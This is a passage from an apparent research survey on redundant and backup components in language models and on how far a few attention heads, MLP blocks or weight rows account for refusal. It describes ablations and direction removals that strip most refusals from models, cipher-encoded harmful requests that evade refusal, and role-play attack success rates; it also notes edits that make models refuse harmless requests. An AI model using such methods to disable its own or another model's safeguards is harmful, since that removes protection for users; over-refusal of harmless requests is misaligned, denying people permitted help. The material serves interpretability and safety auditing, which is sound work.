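Ablating one backup head lowered the score by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name movers were removed, so adding the separate effects of removing the name movers and that head understates their joint effect by 0.26. Ablating another raised the score by 0.36 in the intact model but lowered it by 0.24 without the name movers, so that head switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it. Three others, which closely resemble the name movers, had about the same effect with or without them.

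The sum of components' separate effects can also exceed their joint effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the published circuit and lowered the score by 4.75. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. These effects sum to 6.19, but ablating all 144 heads lowered the score by only 3.68. The 118 heads help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when it is ablated. In a large set of components, shortfalls and overshoots can cancel, so a sum that matches the joint effect is weak evidence that the parts work independently.

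Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about what self-repair means for finding circuits. A circuit search only has to sort components into important and unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after partial repair. Mistakes are more likely for components near the cut-off. This is less reassuring for refusal, where many components may sit near any cut-off, because Siu and colleagues found that much of the refusal direction comes from blocks whose individual contributions are small. Lowering the cut-off would recover some of these components, but not a backup that has no effect in the intact model.

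## Finding redundant and backup components

Researchers can look for backup components that single ablations miss in two main ways. They can start from a corrupted run and restore parts of it, or they can remove the components already found and see which other components have become important.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues describe a circuit as a set of logic gates. In each gate, several components send their outputs to one receiver. An AND gate needs all its senders, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate adds up its senders' contributions.

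They built a one-layer toy transformer in which two attention heads feed one receiver. The receiver's output depends on which heads work:

| Working heads | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Only head 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only head 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A noising experiment starts with both heads working and corrupts one of them. In the AND gate, corrupting either head lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both heads look important. In the OR gate, the output stays at 1, so neither head looks important. A denoising experiment starts with both heads corrupted and restores one of them. Restoring either head raises the OR gate's output from 0 to 1, while the AND gate's output stays at 0. The ADDER gate's output changes in both experiments.

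Noising and denoising both fully recover ADDER gates, but only noising fully recovers AND gates, and only denoising fully recovers OR gates. Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to miss the redundant parts of OR gates.

How much of an OR gate a circuit search misses depends on the method. Edge attribution patching estimates each edge's effect while all the others still work, so it finds neither edge of the toy OR gate. ACDC, a greedy search, tests the edges in turn and removes those that seem unimportant. It drops the first OR edge it tests, which makes the second essential, so the testing order determines which edge remains. EdgePruning, which learns a mask over all edges, also keeps one of the two, and the mask's starting values determine which.

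The second corollary is that the smallest faithful circuit needs every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit, meaning the smallest one whose removal changes the output as much as possible, needs every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate. If a model has one gate of each kind with two edges each, each of these circuits has five edges, but only the full set of six is both faithful and complete. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore discard redundant edges even when it works perfectly.

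The corollaries assume that each receiver connects directly to the output. When gates feed into other gates, cutting a few late edges can stop the behaviour without revealing anything about the earlier edges.

### Separating the gates in a real model

Chen and colleagues used the first corollary to sort the edges of GPT-2 small. They ran each search once with noising and once with denoising. Edges found only by noising count as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges.

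In a check on the Mary and John task, they removed one or two edges leading to the same receiver. Removing two AND edges changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one.

The sorting works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit has many more edges, some ADDER edges will be missing from the denoising circuit and will look like AND edges. The researchers compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges and found the fewest signs of such errors when the sizes were about equal, so they assumed equal sizes throughout. This is a convention, and a model may have different numbers of AND and OR edges.

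The proportions of the three types also depended on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. Edge attribution patching and EdgePruning found far fewer OR edges. EdgePruning also found few AND edges, because it evaluates each edge separately and the edges of an AND gate share one effect. These proportions probably reflect the search methods more than the model. With all three methods, ADDER gates contributed most to the output.

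AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions, while nearly all OR gates received edges from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head. One would expect this pattern if the OR edges are interchangeable.

To find a more complete circuit, Chen and colleagues combined the noising and denoising scores in one search. On three tasks, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing noising circuits of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds. With 30 seeds on the Mary and John task, using both scores reduced the average difference between two 1,000-edge circuits by about 90 edges for EdgePruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for edge attribution patching. The combined circuits were generally about as faithful as the noising circuits, so the researchers describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

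Noising and denoising can both miss components of the same gate. Suppose a receiver needs any two of three senders. Corrupting one sender leaves two, which is enough, and restoring one to a corrupted run leaves the receiver one short. No single test has any effect, so ranking the senders by their individual effects would miss all three. A greedy search would find two, but it would miss the same one with noising and denoising if it tested the senders in the same order. Refusal could contain gates like this if many small contributions together have to pass a threshold.

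### What single changes leave undetermined

The difference between noising and denoising can also serve as a measurement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that a component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus an interaction with the rest of the model:

interaction = s(clean) − s(only this component corrupted) − s(only this component clean) + s(corrupted)

For head 1 in the toy gates, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR, and 2.5 − 1.5 − 1 + 0 = 0 for ADDER. A negative interaction therefore suggests redundancy, and a positive one suggests that the component depends on others. In GPT-2 small, the name mover with the largest denoising effect has an interaction of −2.28. The induction heads and the heads that detect repeated names have positive interactions and almost no denoising effect.

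The sign of an interaction alone does not identify a head's role. The two negative name movers also have positive interactions, but in their case the effect that depends on other heads is harmful.

The choice of prompts also affects how much interaction appears. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings of heads had a correlation of only 0.51 when the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, but 0.92 when it just swapped the two names. A researcher who uses very similar prompts may therefore see little interaction and wrongly conclude that the components work independently. Toy models compiled from programs have a related weakness as tests. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such models, so a search method can do well on them without being able to handle redundancy.

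Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out how much can stay hidden when the experimenter changes one component at a time. Suppose one head feeds another, and the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. If the connection is linear, changing the first head moves the pair along a line b = ma + c, because the second head recomputes. Changing the second head leaves a at its clean value a₀. The experiment visits only these two lines, and the product

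(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both of them. The model's output could depend on this product to any degree without affecting a single measurement.

The gap widens quickly with more components. If the output is a cubic polynomial in a and b, it has 10 coefficients, and changing one component at a time determines only 7 combinations of them, leaving 30 percent undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and 16 determined combinations, so 71 percent is undetermined. With 100 components, 99.8 percent is undetermined.

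Real connections are not exactly linear, so single changes do give some information about such interactions. But in 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction that Kadu and colleagues predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible when they changed both components together. (They measured visibility as a mean square.)

Interactions that are hard to see may also be small, and many may be too small to matter. Kadu and colleagues tested whether a name mover's effect in GPT-2 small changes when an earlier head that steers it is altered. They altered the earlier head, then measured the output twice, once with the name mover held at its clean output and once with a replacement. The name mover's effect changed by only 2.6 percent of its typical size in the median run, and a repeat on 24 new prompts also found small changes. They treat this result as exploratory, and it covers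 only one connection.

### How the backup name movers came to light

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated the three name movers they had already identified and expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They then measured every head's direct effect again in the ablated model and selected the eight heads with the largest effects.

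Of these eight heads, four closely resemble the name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. One mostly attends to the first mention of the repeated name and copies it, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these heads matter together by setting their outputs to zero and recording the drop in the logit difference, or margin. The margin is 2.57 in the intact model.

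| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone does little damage. Removing both reduces the margin by 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each of the eleven heads separately. About half the margin still remains, so the eleven heads are not the whole mechanism.

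The direct contributions also suggest that other heads take part. After the three name movers were removed, the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. Some of those 133 heads may simply have stopped opposing the answer, as in the standing-opponent account of self-repair.

### Conditional co-ablation, step by step

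Wang and colleagues knew which heads to remove and what their replacements might look like. Conditional co-ablation automates the search for the replacements. The researcher supplies a set S of components already known to matter, and the method ranks all the others:

1. Run the intact model and save its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate u alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate all of S together and save the new logits.
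4. With S still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and record the further change.
5. Rank the candidates by how much the size of their effect has grown.

The score is

growth(u) = size(effect of u with S removed) − size(effect of u with S present)

A head whose effect is the same before and after S is removed scores zero, however large that effect is. A backup should score high because its effect is small while S is present and larger once S is removed.

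To measure size, Gong and colleagues use the whole vocabulary. If vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i and pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to it, then

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no effect, which makes sense because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The researcher does not have to specify the right answer. On the other hand, the score ignores direction, so a component that does more harm after the removal can rank as high as one that helps.

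With n candidates, the method takes 2n + 2 runs over the prompts. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, this took six minutes on one graphics processor with 48 prompts. Testing finer units would take many more runs, about 22,000 for the neurons in a single MLP block of Llama-7B.

### Why scores from the intact model can fail

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to any score based only on a component's own behaviour in the intact model. Their proof constructs two candidates that look identical. Let q be 1 while S works and 0 after its removal, and let b be the activity of a backup, which is 1 unless the experimenter ablates it. The strength of the behaviour is

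q + (1 − q)b

A second candidate, n, has the same activity as b but does not appear in the formula. While S works, q is 1, so the strength is 1 whatever b is. Ablating b therefore changes nothing, and attribution patching also gives zero because the slope with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. Both methods give the same results for n. Once S is removed, the strength equals b, so ablating b removes the whole behaviour, while ablating n still does nothing.

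The proof covers scores computed for each component separately, so it does not rule out comparing components with each other in the intact model. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output strength rises and falls with that of the name movers. This ranking found the backups almost as well as their own method did.

The formula is an OR gate, so denoising could also find this backup. Restoring b in a corrupted run, where q is 0, raises the strength from 0 to 1. Real backups can be harder to find this way because their own output may change. One backup head in GPT-2 small directly adds 0.07 to the margin in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers are removed. Denoising inserts the head's output from the intact model, so it would understate how much the head can add when the name movers are missing.

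### The interactions behind the growth

The change in a candidate's effect has an exact decomposition. If S contains two components, s and t, then

change in u's effect = interaction(u, s) + interaction(u, t) + interaction(u, s, t)

The last term is the joint effect of all three minus their separate effects and pairwise interactions. For a larger S, the sum runs over every non-empty subset of S. Three removed components give 7 terms, and ten give 1,023. Conditional co-ablation measures the total of these terms without computing each one, although terms with opposite signs can cancel.

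Sometimes only the higher-order terms matter. Suppose s, t and u can each supply the same 6 points of a behaviour alone. Ablating any one or two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero, but ablating all three removes the 6 points. Once S = {s, t} is ablated, the logit change caused by ablating u grows from 0 to 6 points, so the method finds u.

However, the method fails if the researcher knows only about s. With s removed, t and u can still substitute for each other, so ablating either one alone has no effect and both have zero growth. The researcher could add t to S and repeat the search, but the scores give no reason to choose t. The method could therefore fail on a behaviour with many layers of redundancy for the same reason that single ablation does.

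On the Mary and John task, a version with only pairwise interactions found the backup components nearly as well as the version with higher-order terms, though it took about twice as many runs.

### Results on the documented backups

Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as S and checked where the eight documented backups ranked among the other 141 heads. They scored the ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

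| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing S | 0.758 |
| Similar rise and fall to the name movers | 0.93 |
| The best gradient method, compared before and after | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement in the table seems to come from comparing the two states, since the same gradient method's AUC rises from 0.665 to 0.938 when it is used this way. Dividing the second effect by the first, instead of subtracting, raised the AUC to 0.984, but the difference was not statistically significant.

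The ranking had an AUC of 0.941 but performed less well at the top, where a researcher would look first. The top 8 contained only 4 of the documented backups, and the top 20 contained 6.

The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change to the output and depth in the model. Removing the 16 best-matched sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so general damage doesn't explain the recovery. Adding one unrelated head to the correct S lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Leaving some of the name movers out of S did no harm, and including just one was enough for an AUC of 0.94.

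All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a method that merely favoured late heads would also score well. When only heads in those layers were compared, the AUC was still 0.909, against 0.691 for single ablation. Holding the normalisation scale fixed raised the AUC across all heads to 0.983, so normalisation does not explain the result.

This test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by their effects after the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set from the intact model, using five heads that attend to and copy the right name but contribute little directly. Three of the five were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

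### Whether the recovered heads complete the circuit

A backup component should restore part of the behaviour when the main components are removed. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top eight heads from their ranking at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. Holding the heads that rise and fall with the name movers caused an even larger drop, 1.97, so a large drop does not prove that a method has found the right heads.

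They also measured incompleteness by removing the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and comparing how far the margin fell in each. When the circuit lacked the backups, the two drops differed by 0.47. Adding the top eight heads to it reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding eight random heads raised it slightly to 0.50. The difference for the documented circuit was 0.30.

This result is encouraging, but it applies Wang and colleagues' test to only one choice of K, the set that the method was built around. The greedy search in the original study found much larger gaps by removing mixtures of heads. A better score also doesn't guarantee the right explanation. Choosing the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup.

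In another comparison, the selected heads had a smaller advantage over random heads. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and their eight selected heads, then compared the margin with its value after removing the name movers and the documented backups. The average difference was 0.99, versus 1.24 when they removed random heads instead of the selected ones.

### Other models and refusal

Nobody has documented backup heads in the other models that Gong and colleagues used, so they could test only whether the selected heads mattered. They tested eight models with up to 8 billion parameters on repeated sequences of random tokens. They took the four strongest induction heads as S, removed them together with the ten highest-ranked other heads, and measured how much worse each model became at continuing the sequence.

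In all eight models, the damage was greater than that from removing ten random heads, by a factor of 1.9 to 22. The factor averaged 6.70 over model families. The best gradient method averaged 6.86 without any information from the damaged model, so this test gives no clear reason to prefer the new method. The test also gives higher scores for choosing heads that were important all along, which the new method is supposed to exclude. A more direct test on GPT-2 small compared the growth scores with how much repair each head contributed, for four different groups of removed heads. The average rank correlation was only 0.12.

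Neither Chen and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues tested refusal. An auditor could use the ten reported heads of a refusal circuit as S and rank the remaining components. For a model the size of Qwen3-8B, that would take 2,358 runs over the prompts, which is practical. The larger difficulty is that S would be uncertain. If some of the ten heads had little to do with refusal, they could make the ranking less accurate, and if hundreds of other components could each compensate for the rest, perhaps none would show much growth.

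The results would also be harder to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that when a function is spread across many components, the interactions between them mix many contributions and no longer point to distinct mechanisms. The growth score counts any change in the output, so a component that keeps sentences grammatical could rank highly alongside one that restores refusal. The auditor would have to ablate the highest-ranked candidates together with the original ten and read the model's replies.

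## How much of refusal the top-ranked attention heads explain

The auditor's list of ten heads fits an earlier view of refusal, that a few attention heads account for most of a model's safety behaviour. According to Frank's summary, *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributed safety behaviour to a sparse set of heads. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites a later study by Huang and colleagues that traced safety in Llama models to 50 heads.

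Results like these show that some heads matter much more than others, but not how much of refusal the top-ranked heads account for. Newer measurements of that share differ widely, depending on how the researchers ranked the heads and whether they looked at the model's internal signal or its replies.

### The trigger head that ranked 292nd

Frank looked for the heads that turn the detection of a sensitive request into a refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the best candidate for a trigger was the head mentioned earlier, which adds little to refusal tokens directly but drives several later heads. Its rank depended heavily on the measurement:

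| Measurement | Rank of the candidate trigger |
|---|---|
| Direct effect on refusal tokens, 24 prompt pairs | 149th of 1,152 |
| Direct effect on refusal tokens, 120 prompt pairs | 292nd of 1,152 |
| Altering the head's output along the direction that marks sensitive prompts | 6th |
| Swapping the head's output between paired prompts | 1st of the 10 tested |

An auditor who examined only the top hundred heads by direct effect would have missed this head. It may not be the model's best trigger, though, because Frank ran the swap test on only ten heads.

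To score a swap, Frank let the model answer the control prompt and measured how unlikely that answer was after each of the two prompts. The difference is the gap to be explained. Replacing the candidate trigger's output on the sensitive prompt with its output on the control prompt closed 1.13 percent of the gap. The reverse swap opened 0.34 percent of it. These effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance. When Frank randomly flipped the signs of the measured effects 10,000 times, the joint effect was never as large.

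The figure of about 1 percent probably understates the head's role in refusal, because much of the gap comes from things other than refusal. The Qwen3-8B prompts are questions about Chinese politics, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the control for that example is the same question about the Berlin Wall. Even if the model answered both questions freely, it would be unlikely to answer the Tiananmen question with facts about the Berlin Wall. Automated scoring also found refusals in only 9 of the 120 replies to the sensitive prompts. The measurement is therefore weak evidence about how Qwen3-8B refuses harmful requests.

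Single heads had small effects in other models too. The best candidate head closed 3.4 percent of the gap in Phi-4-mini, 8.4 percent in Gemma-2-2B, and between 1.0 and 4.7 percent in nine more models with up to 72 billion parameters. In one test, swapping ten heads that push towards refusal had 3.3 times the effect of swapping the trigger alone, so most of the gap probably remained.

### Ten heads and the model's replies

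The replies changed much more than these internal shares would suggest. Frank altered groups of Phi-4-mini's 768 attention heads and asked human judges whether the model still refused harmful requests.

| Heads altered | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The candidate trigger | 32 |
| Five heads in one layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in another layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
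| A different group of 26 heads across several layers | 14 |

Altering ten heads, 1.3 percent of the model's total, removed three quarters of the refusals. This is strong evidence that a few heads can have a large effect on refusal. It is weaker evidence that these heads are specific to refusal, because none of the six conditions altered ten randomly chosen heads. The judges labelled only whether a reply was a refusal, so the table doesn't show how many of the other replies were useful or even coherent.

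The small effects in the table are uncertain. For each single-layer group, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 3. The single-head result is compatible with a loss of up to 15 points.

Even so, the contrast between the single-layer groups and the ten heads is too large to be noise. Heads in other layers may make up for a loss within one layer, as in the backup examples. A threshold could also produce this pattern without any backup. If the model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds some level, a small reduction changes almost no replies and a larger one changes most.

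A separate experiment suggests that the trigger in Phi-4-mini can start a refusal even though refusal rarely depends on it. When Frank wrote harmful requests in a simple cipher, the model stopped refusing and mostly treated the text as a puzzle. Restoring the trigger's output from the plain version of each request brought back refusals in 58 of 120 replies, whereas altering the same head on plain requests had removed only one refusal in 33. We would expect this pattern from an OR gate, so a ranking by single ablations could place the head low. However, only an automated classifier scored the cipher replies. In Qwen3-8B, restoring the trigger, or up to ten heads, brought back no refusals, though that model had refused few of the plain requests.

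### Why 26 heads did less than ten

Altering 26 heads left more refusals than altering ten, which seems odd, but the 26 were not the same ten plus 16 more. They were selected separately at an earlier stage of the work, which Frank calls "mixed".

Removing a larger, mixed group of heads could weaken refusal less than removing a smaller group that all support it, because some heads work against refusal. Suppose 14 heads each add 1 to the refusal signal and six each subtract 1, for a total of 8. Removing ten of the heads that add leaves a signal of −2. If the group of 26 contains 12 heads that add, all six that subtract and eight that do nothing, removing it leaves 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

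Frank analysed heads whose output changes under the cipher and found that one group pushed towards refusal and another pushed away from it. The leading heads of the two groups moved in opposite directions from prompt to prompt, with a correlation of −0.86. But Frank did not test whether opposing heads explain the result for the 26 heads.

The difference between the two groups' effects could easily be chance. The ten-head group lowered the refusal rate by 76 percentage points, with an interval of 56 to 87, and the 26-head group lowered it by 58, with an interval of 38 to 73. The intervals overlap, and a Fisher exact test comparing 8 of 33 replies with 14 of 33 gives a p-value of about 0.2. The two conditions also used partly different prompts. The safer conclusion is that the number of heads is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

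### Almost no change in Gemma

When Frank altered together all the selected bands of heads in Gemma-2-2B, refusals fell only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30. A comparable automated test of the 26-head group in Phi-4-mini had reduced refusals from 30 to 18.

This result was unexpected given the internal measurements. Gemma's candidate trigger closed a larger share of the gap than the other two models' triggers did, and ablating it weakened two of the three later heads that Frank tested. The model's refusal signal may have been so far above the threshold that a large reduction changed nothing, or the MLP blocks and the remaining heads may have been enough to sustain refusal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations with 30 replies and an automated classifier. It does show that a circuit can pass several internal tests and still give little control over refusals.

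### Shares of the refusal direction

A researcher can get a more detailed curve by measuring what each head writes along the refusal direction. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) did this for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2, measuring at the last token before the reply, halfway through the model's 32 layers.

One head accounted for 11.7 percent of the total score, and the top ten accounted for 45 percent. It took 67 heads to reach 80 percent, so the score is more concentrated than in the 1/rank example, where reaching 80 percent took 224 components.

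The top ten heads' 45 percent is a share of the attention heads' summed score, which excludes the MLP blocks. Those blocks supplied 38 percent of everything written along the direction. If the heads supplied the other 62 percent and the score tracks the write closely, the top ten heads account for roughly 0.45 × 0.62, or 28 percent, of the total write. The conversion is rough because the score adjusts each head's write slightly.

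The score also omits the sign of each head's contribution. One of the ten heads pushes against refusal, but its score is counted as positive in the 45 percent total. Counting it as negative lowers the total to about 40 percent of the same denominator. A reader could easily take the original figure to mean that all ten heads support refusal.

The MLP share varies with the model and the prompts. Reblitz-Richardson measured 30 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Frank measured direct effects on refusal tokens in Qwen3-8B and found that the MLP blocks supplied about 23 percent on a varied set of political questions and about 61 percent on questions about a single topic. A list of heads may therefore cover most of the direct signal on one set of prompts and well under half on another.

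### Why a share of the direction is not a share of refusals

Suppose a model refuses whenever its projection on the refusal direction is above 6, and a harmful request gives a projection of 10. Removing 38 percent of the projection leaves 6.2, so the model still refuses. Removing 45 percent leaves 5.5, so it no longer refuses. A small difference in how much of the projection a component supplies can therefore determine whether it is responsible for all of the refusals or none.

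Reblitz-Richardson removed the projection onto the refusal direction at a single layer of OLMo-3 and read the replies to 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 78, although they should have disappeared if that projection determined them. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly complied with 17, and the changed replies were all coherent. Removing any of five random directions changed no decisions.

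So even 100 percent of what is written along the direction at that layer does not correspond to a fixed share of refusals, because later layers can write along the direction again and may also respond to the change in other ways. When Reblitz-Richardson instead removed the direction by editing the model's weights, refusals on the same kind of request fell from 57.5 percent to zero. The direction clearly matters in OLMo-3, but its effect depends on how and where the experimenter removes it.

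Frank compared an internal projection with refusals more directly, using 96 replies from Phi-4-mini under five head alterations. Across all the alterations, the change in the projection correlated with refusal at 0.43, but this mostly reflected differences between alterations. Among replies under the same alteration, the correlation was −0.09, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.22. This is a weak test because three of the five alterations produced almost no variation in refusals, but it gives no support for using the projection to predict which requests a model will refuse.

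### The spread differs between models

The weight-level test also gave different results in different models. Removing the refusal direction ended refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, as it had in OLMo-3, but in Llama-3.1-8B the refusal rate fell only from 90 to 47.5 percent. A list of heads that fully explained the direction could therefore leave about half of Llama's refusals unexplained. Either other components restore the signal after the edit, or refusal also uses other directions.

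Single heads also seem to have less influence in larger models. Frank compared a smaller and a larger model in four families and measured the largest effect that altering any single head had on the internal endpoint. The effect was weaker in the larger model in every family, by a factor of 1.3 in Qwen3, 8 in Gemma-2, 17 in Phi-4 and 57 in Qwen2.5. This could have other explanations, including a pipeline that picks worse candidates as the number of heads grows. In the swap test, the best candidate's share of the gap also fell in three families, though by smaller factors: from 8.4 to 1.9 percent in Gemma-2, from 3.4 to 2.6 percent in Phi-4 and from 2.4 to 1.3 percent in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, it rose from 1.1 to 3.2 percent.

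The heads also sit at different depths. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model can't answer, such as questions about a person who does not exist. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, each containing a harmful request, an unanswerable question, and a matched harmless or answerable version of each. They then trained three models to handle both kinds of refusal.

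Refusals of the two kinds moved the residual stream in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Son and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly they wrote along the shared part of these directions. The top five heads were all in the last fifth of the model in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but were spread from about 12 to 60 percent of the way through Gemma-2-9B. In all three models, ablating the top five heads lowered the projection onto the shared part more than ablating random heads did.

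The heads responsible for the part of the signal specific to unanswerable questions were harder to isolate in Gemma. Ablating the top ten generally lowered that part on unanswerable questions, but in Gemma it raised the signal on harmful requests. The last MLP blocks also contributed to that part, more strongly on unanswerable questions than on harmful requests.

Son and colleagues describe the refusal signal as belonging to a fairly small subset of heads, because most heads score close to zero. But many scores close to zero can add up to a large share, and they did not report the total. They also measured the projection rather than refusals, so the experiment doesn't show how many refusals the top heads control. They kept only prompts on which all three original and all three retrained models behaved as intended. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves out the borderline requests,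 where small contributions are most likely to determine the reply.

Some of the difference in depth comes from where researchers read the direction. Reblitz-Richardson read it halfway through OLMo-3, so heads in the second half could not appear in the ranking. A researcher who reads it near the output will find later heads, even in the same model.

### Training methods and the balance between heads and MLP blocks

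Most of the refusal direction in OLMo-3 appears to come from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Reblitz-Richardson computed the same kind of direction in the base model and found that its cosine similarity with the final model's direction was only 0.155. If the direction does come from post-training, the components that produce it might depend on the training method.

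Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good replies. A reasoning-augmented version adds an explicit chain of reasoning before each safety decision. ORPO, a preference method, gives the model a preferred and a rejected reply to each prompt. They then picked the five layers with the largest effects and measured the effects of the MLP blocks and leading heads in those layers. A positive effect means a component supports refusal, and a negative effect means it works against refusal.

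| Model | Supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One head dominates, at −0.33 | One MLP block dominates, at +0.90 | Spread over MLP blocks |
| Gemma-2-9B | All tested parts between +0.24 and +0.47 | MLP blocks at −0.44 and +0.25, heads near zero | All tested parts between +0.24 and +0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP blocks dominate | MLP blocks dominate, one at −0.36 | MLP block at +0.48, top head at +0.19 |

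Only the supervised Llama model fits the idea that a single head dominates, and that head works against refusal. In Qwen3-8B, heads played a minor role under all three methods, so an auditor who looked only at heads would do worst on that model.

The numbers in the table are not shares of refusal. Nguyen and colleagues measured only the leading components, so the table doesn't show how much the rest of the model contributes. The effects also overlap. If 1 stands for the whole effect, five MLP blocks in Gemma with at least 0.24 each add up to at least 1.2, before counting any heads. As with the gates, separate effects that add up to more than the whole are evidence that the components interact.

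Gemma also shows why the top of a ranking can be arbitrary: when many components have nearly the same effect, a small change in the prompts can change which ones rank highest. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the component rankings for Gemma's supervised and ORPO versions had average rank correlations of only 0.45 and 0.39. In the version trained with reasoning, the effects varied more across components, and the ranking was much more stable, at 0.93.

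The comparison between methods isn't fully controlled, because ORPO used 11,179 prompts while the other two methods used 20,000, of which 16,000 were harmless. Some of the difference attributed to ORPO could come from its data. Nguyen and colleagues also trained with a single seed, so the table doesn't show how much two runs of the same method would differ.

The paper suggests that supervised models are easier to fool with role-play and similar attacks because their refusal depends on heads, but the evidence is thin. In Gemma, effects are spread about as evenly across components in the supervised version as in the ORPO version. Yet attacks from one benchmark succeeded 31 percent of the time against the supervised version and never against the ORPO version, so something other than the balance between heads and MLP blocks must explain the difference.

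### The same question for neurons

Because MLP blocks supply so much of the signal, researchers have also ranked smaller units inside them. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked "neuron rows", the rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row computes one number in the output of an attention or MLP step, so a row is smaller than a head and is not always a neuron in the usual sense.

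Their experiment runs in the opposite direction from Frank's. They zeroed the rows they found to favour compliance with harmful requests, which should increase refusals. They tested four chat models on five types of harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing rows chosen by either of two attribution methods, or by a combination of them, raised refusals of hate and crime requests to between 82 and 95 percent, while refusals of the matched harmless requests stayed at or below 8 percent.

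The choice of rows within each layer mattered. For one method, Eswar and colleagues built control sets with the same number of randomly chosen rows in every layer:

| Type of request | Refusals with the chosen rows zeroed | With random rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

The ten-head test in Phi-4-mini lacked this kind of control. But the two attribution methods chose largely different rows. Their top 1 percent lists had a Jaccard index of 0.03 to 0.06, so each list shared only about 6 to 11 percent of its rows with the other. Random lists of that size would have an index of about 0.005. Both methods still raised refusals, and Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient.

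A top-ranked list from either method would pass a test of whether its rows can change refusal, even though it omits most of the rows on the other list. Eswar and colleagues say they did not test necessity. Their result also concerns rows that hold refusal back, so it suggests there are many ways to weaken compliance but is only indirect evidence about how many components produce refusal in the unedited model.

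The edits had side effects too. On a harder benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, the refusal rate rose from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent. Zeroing the rows for hate or crime lowered the score on a school mathematics test by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal requests, the edits removed up to 10 percent of all rows and reduced the mathematics score to about zero. Part of the added refusal therefore probably reflects a general tendency to refuse, and in the medical and legal cases the model is badly damaged.

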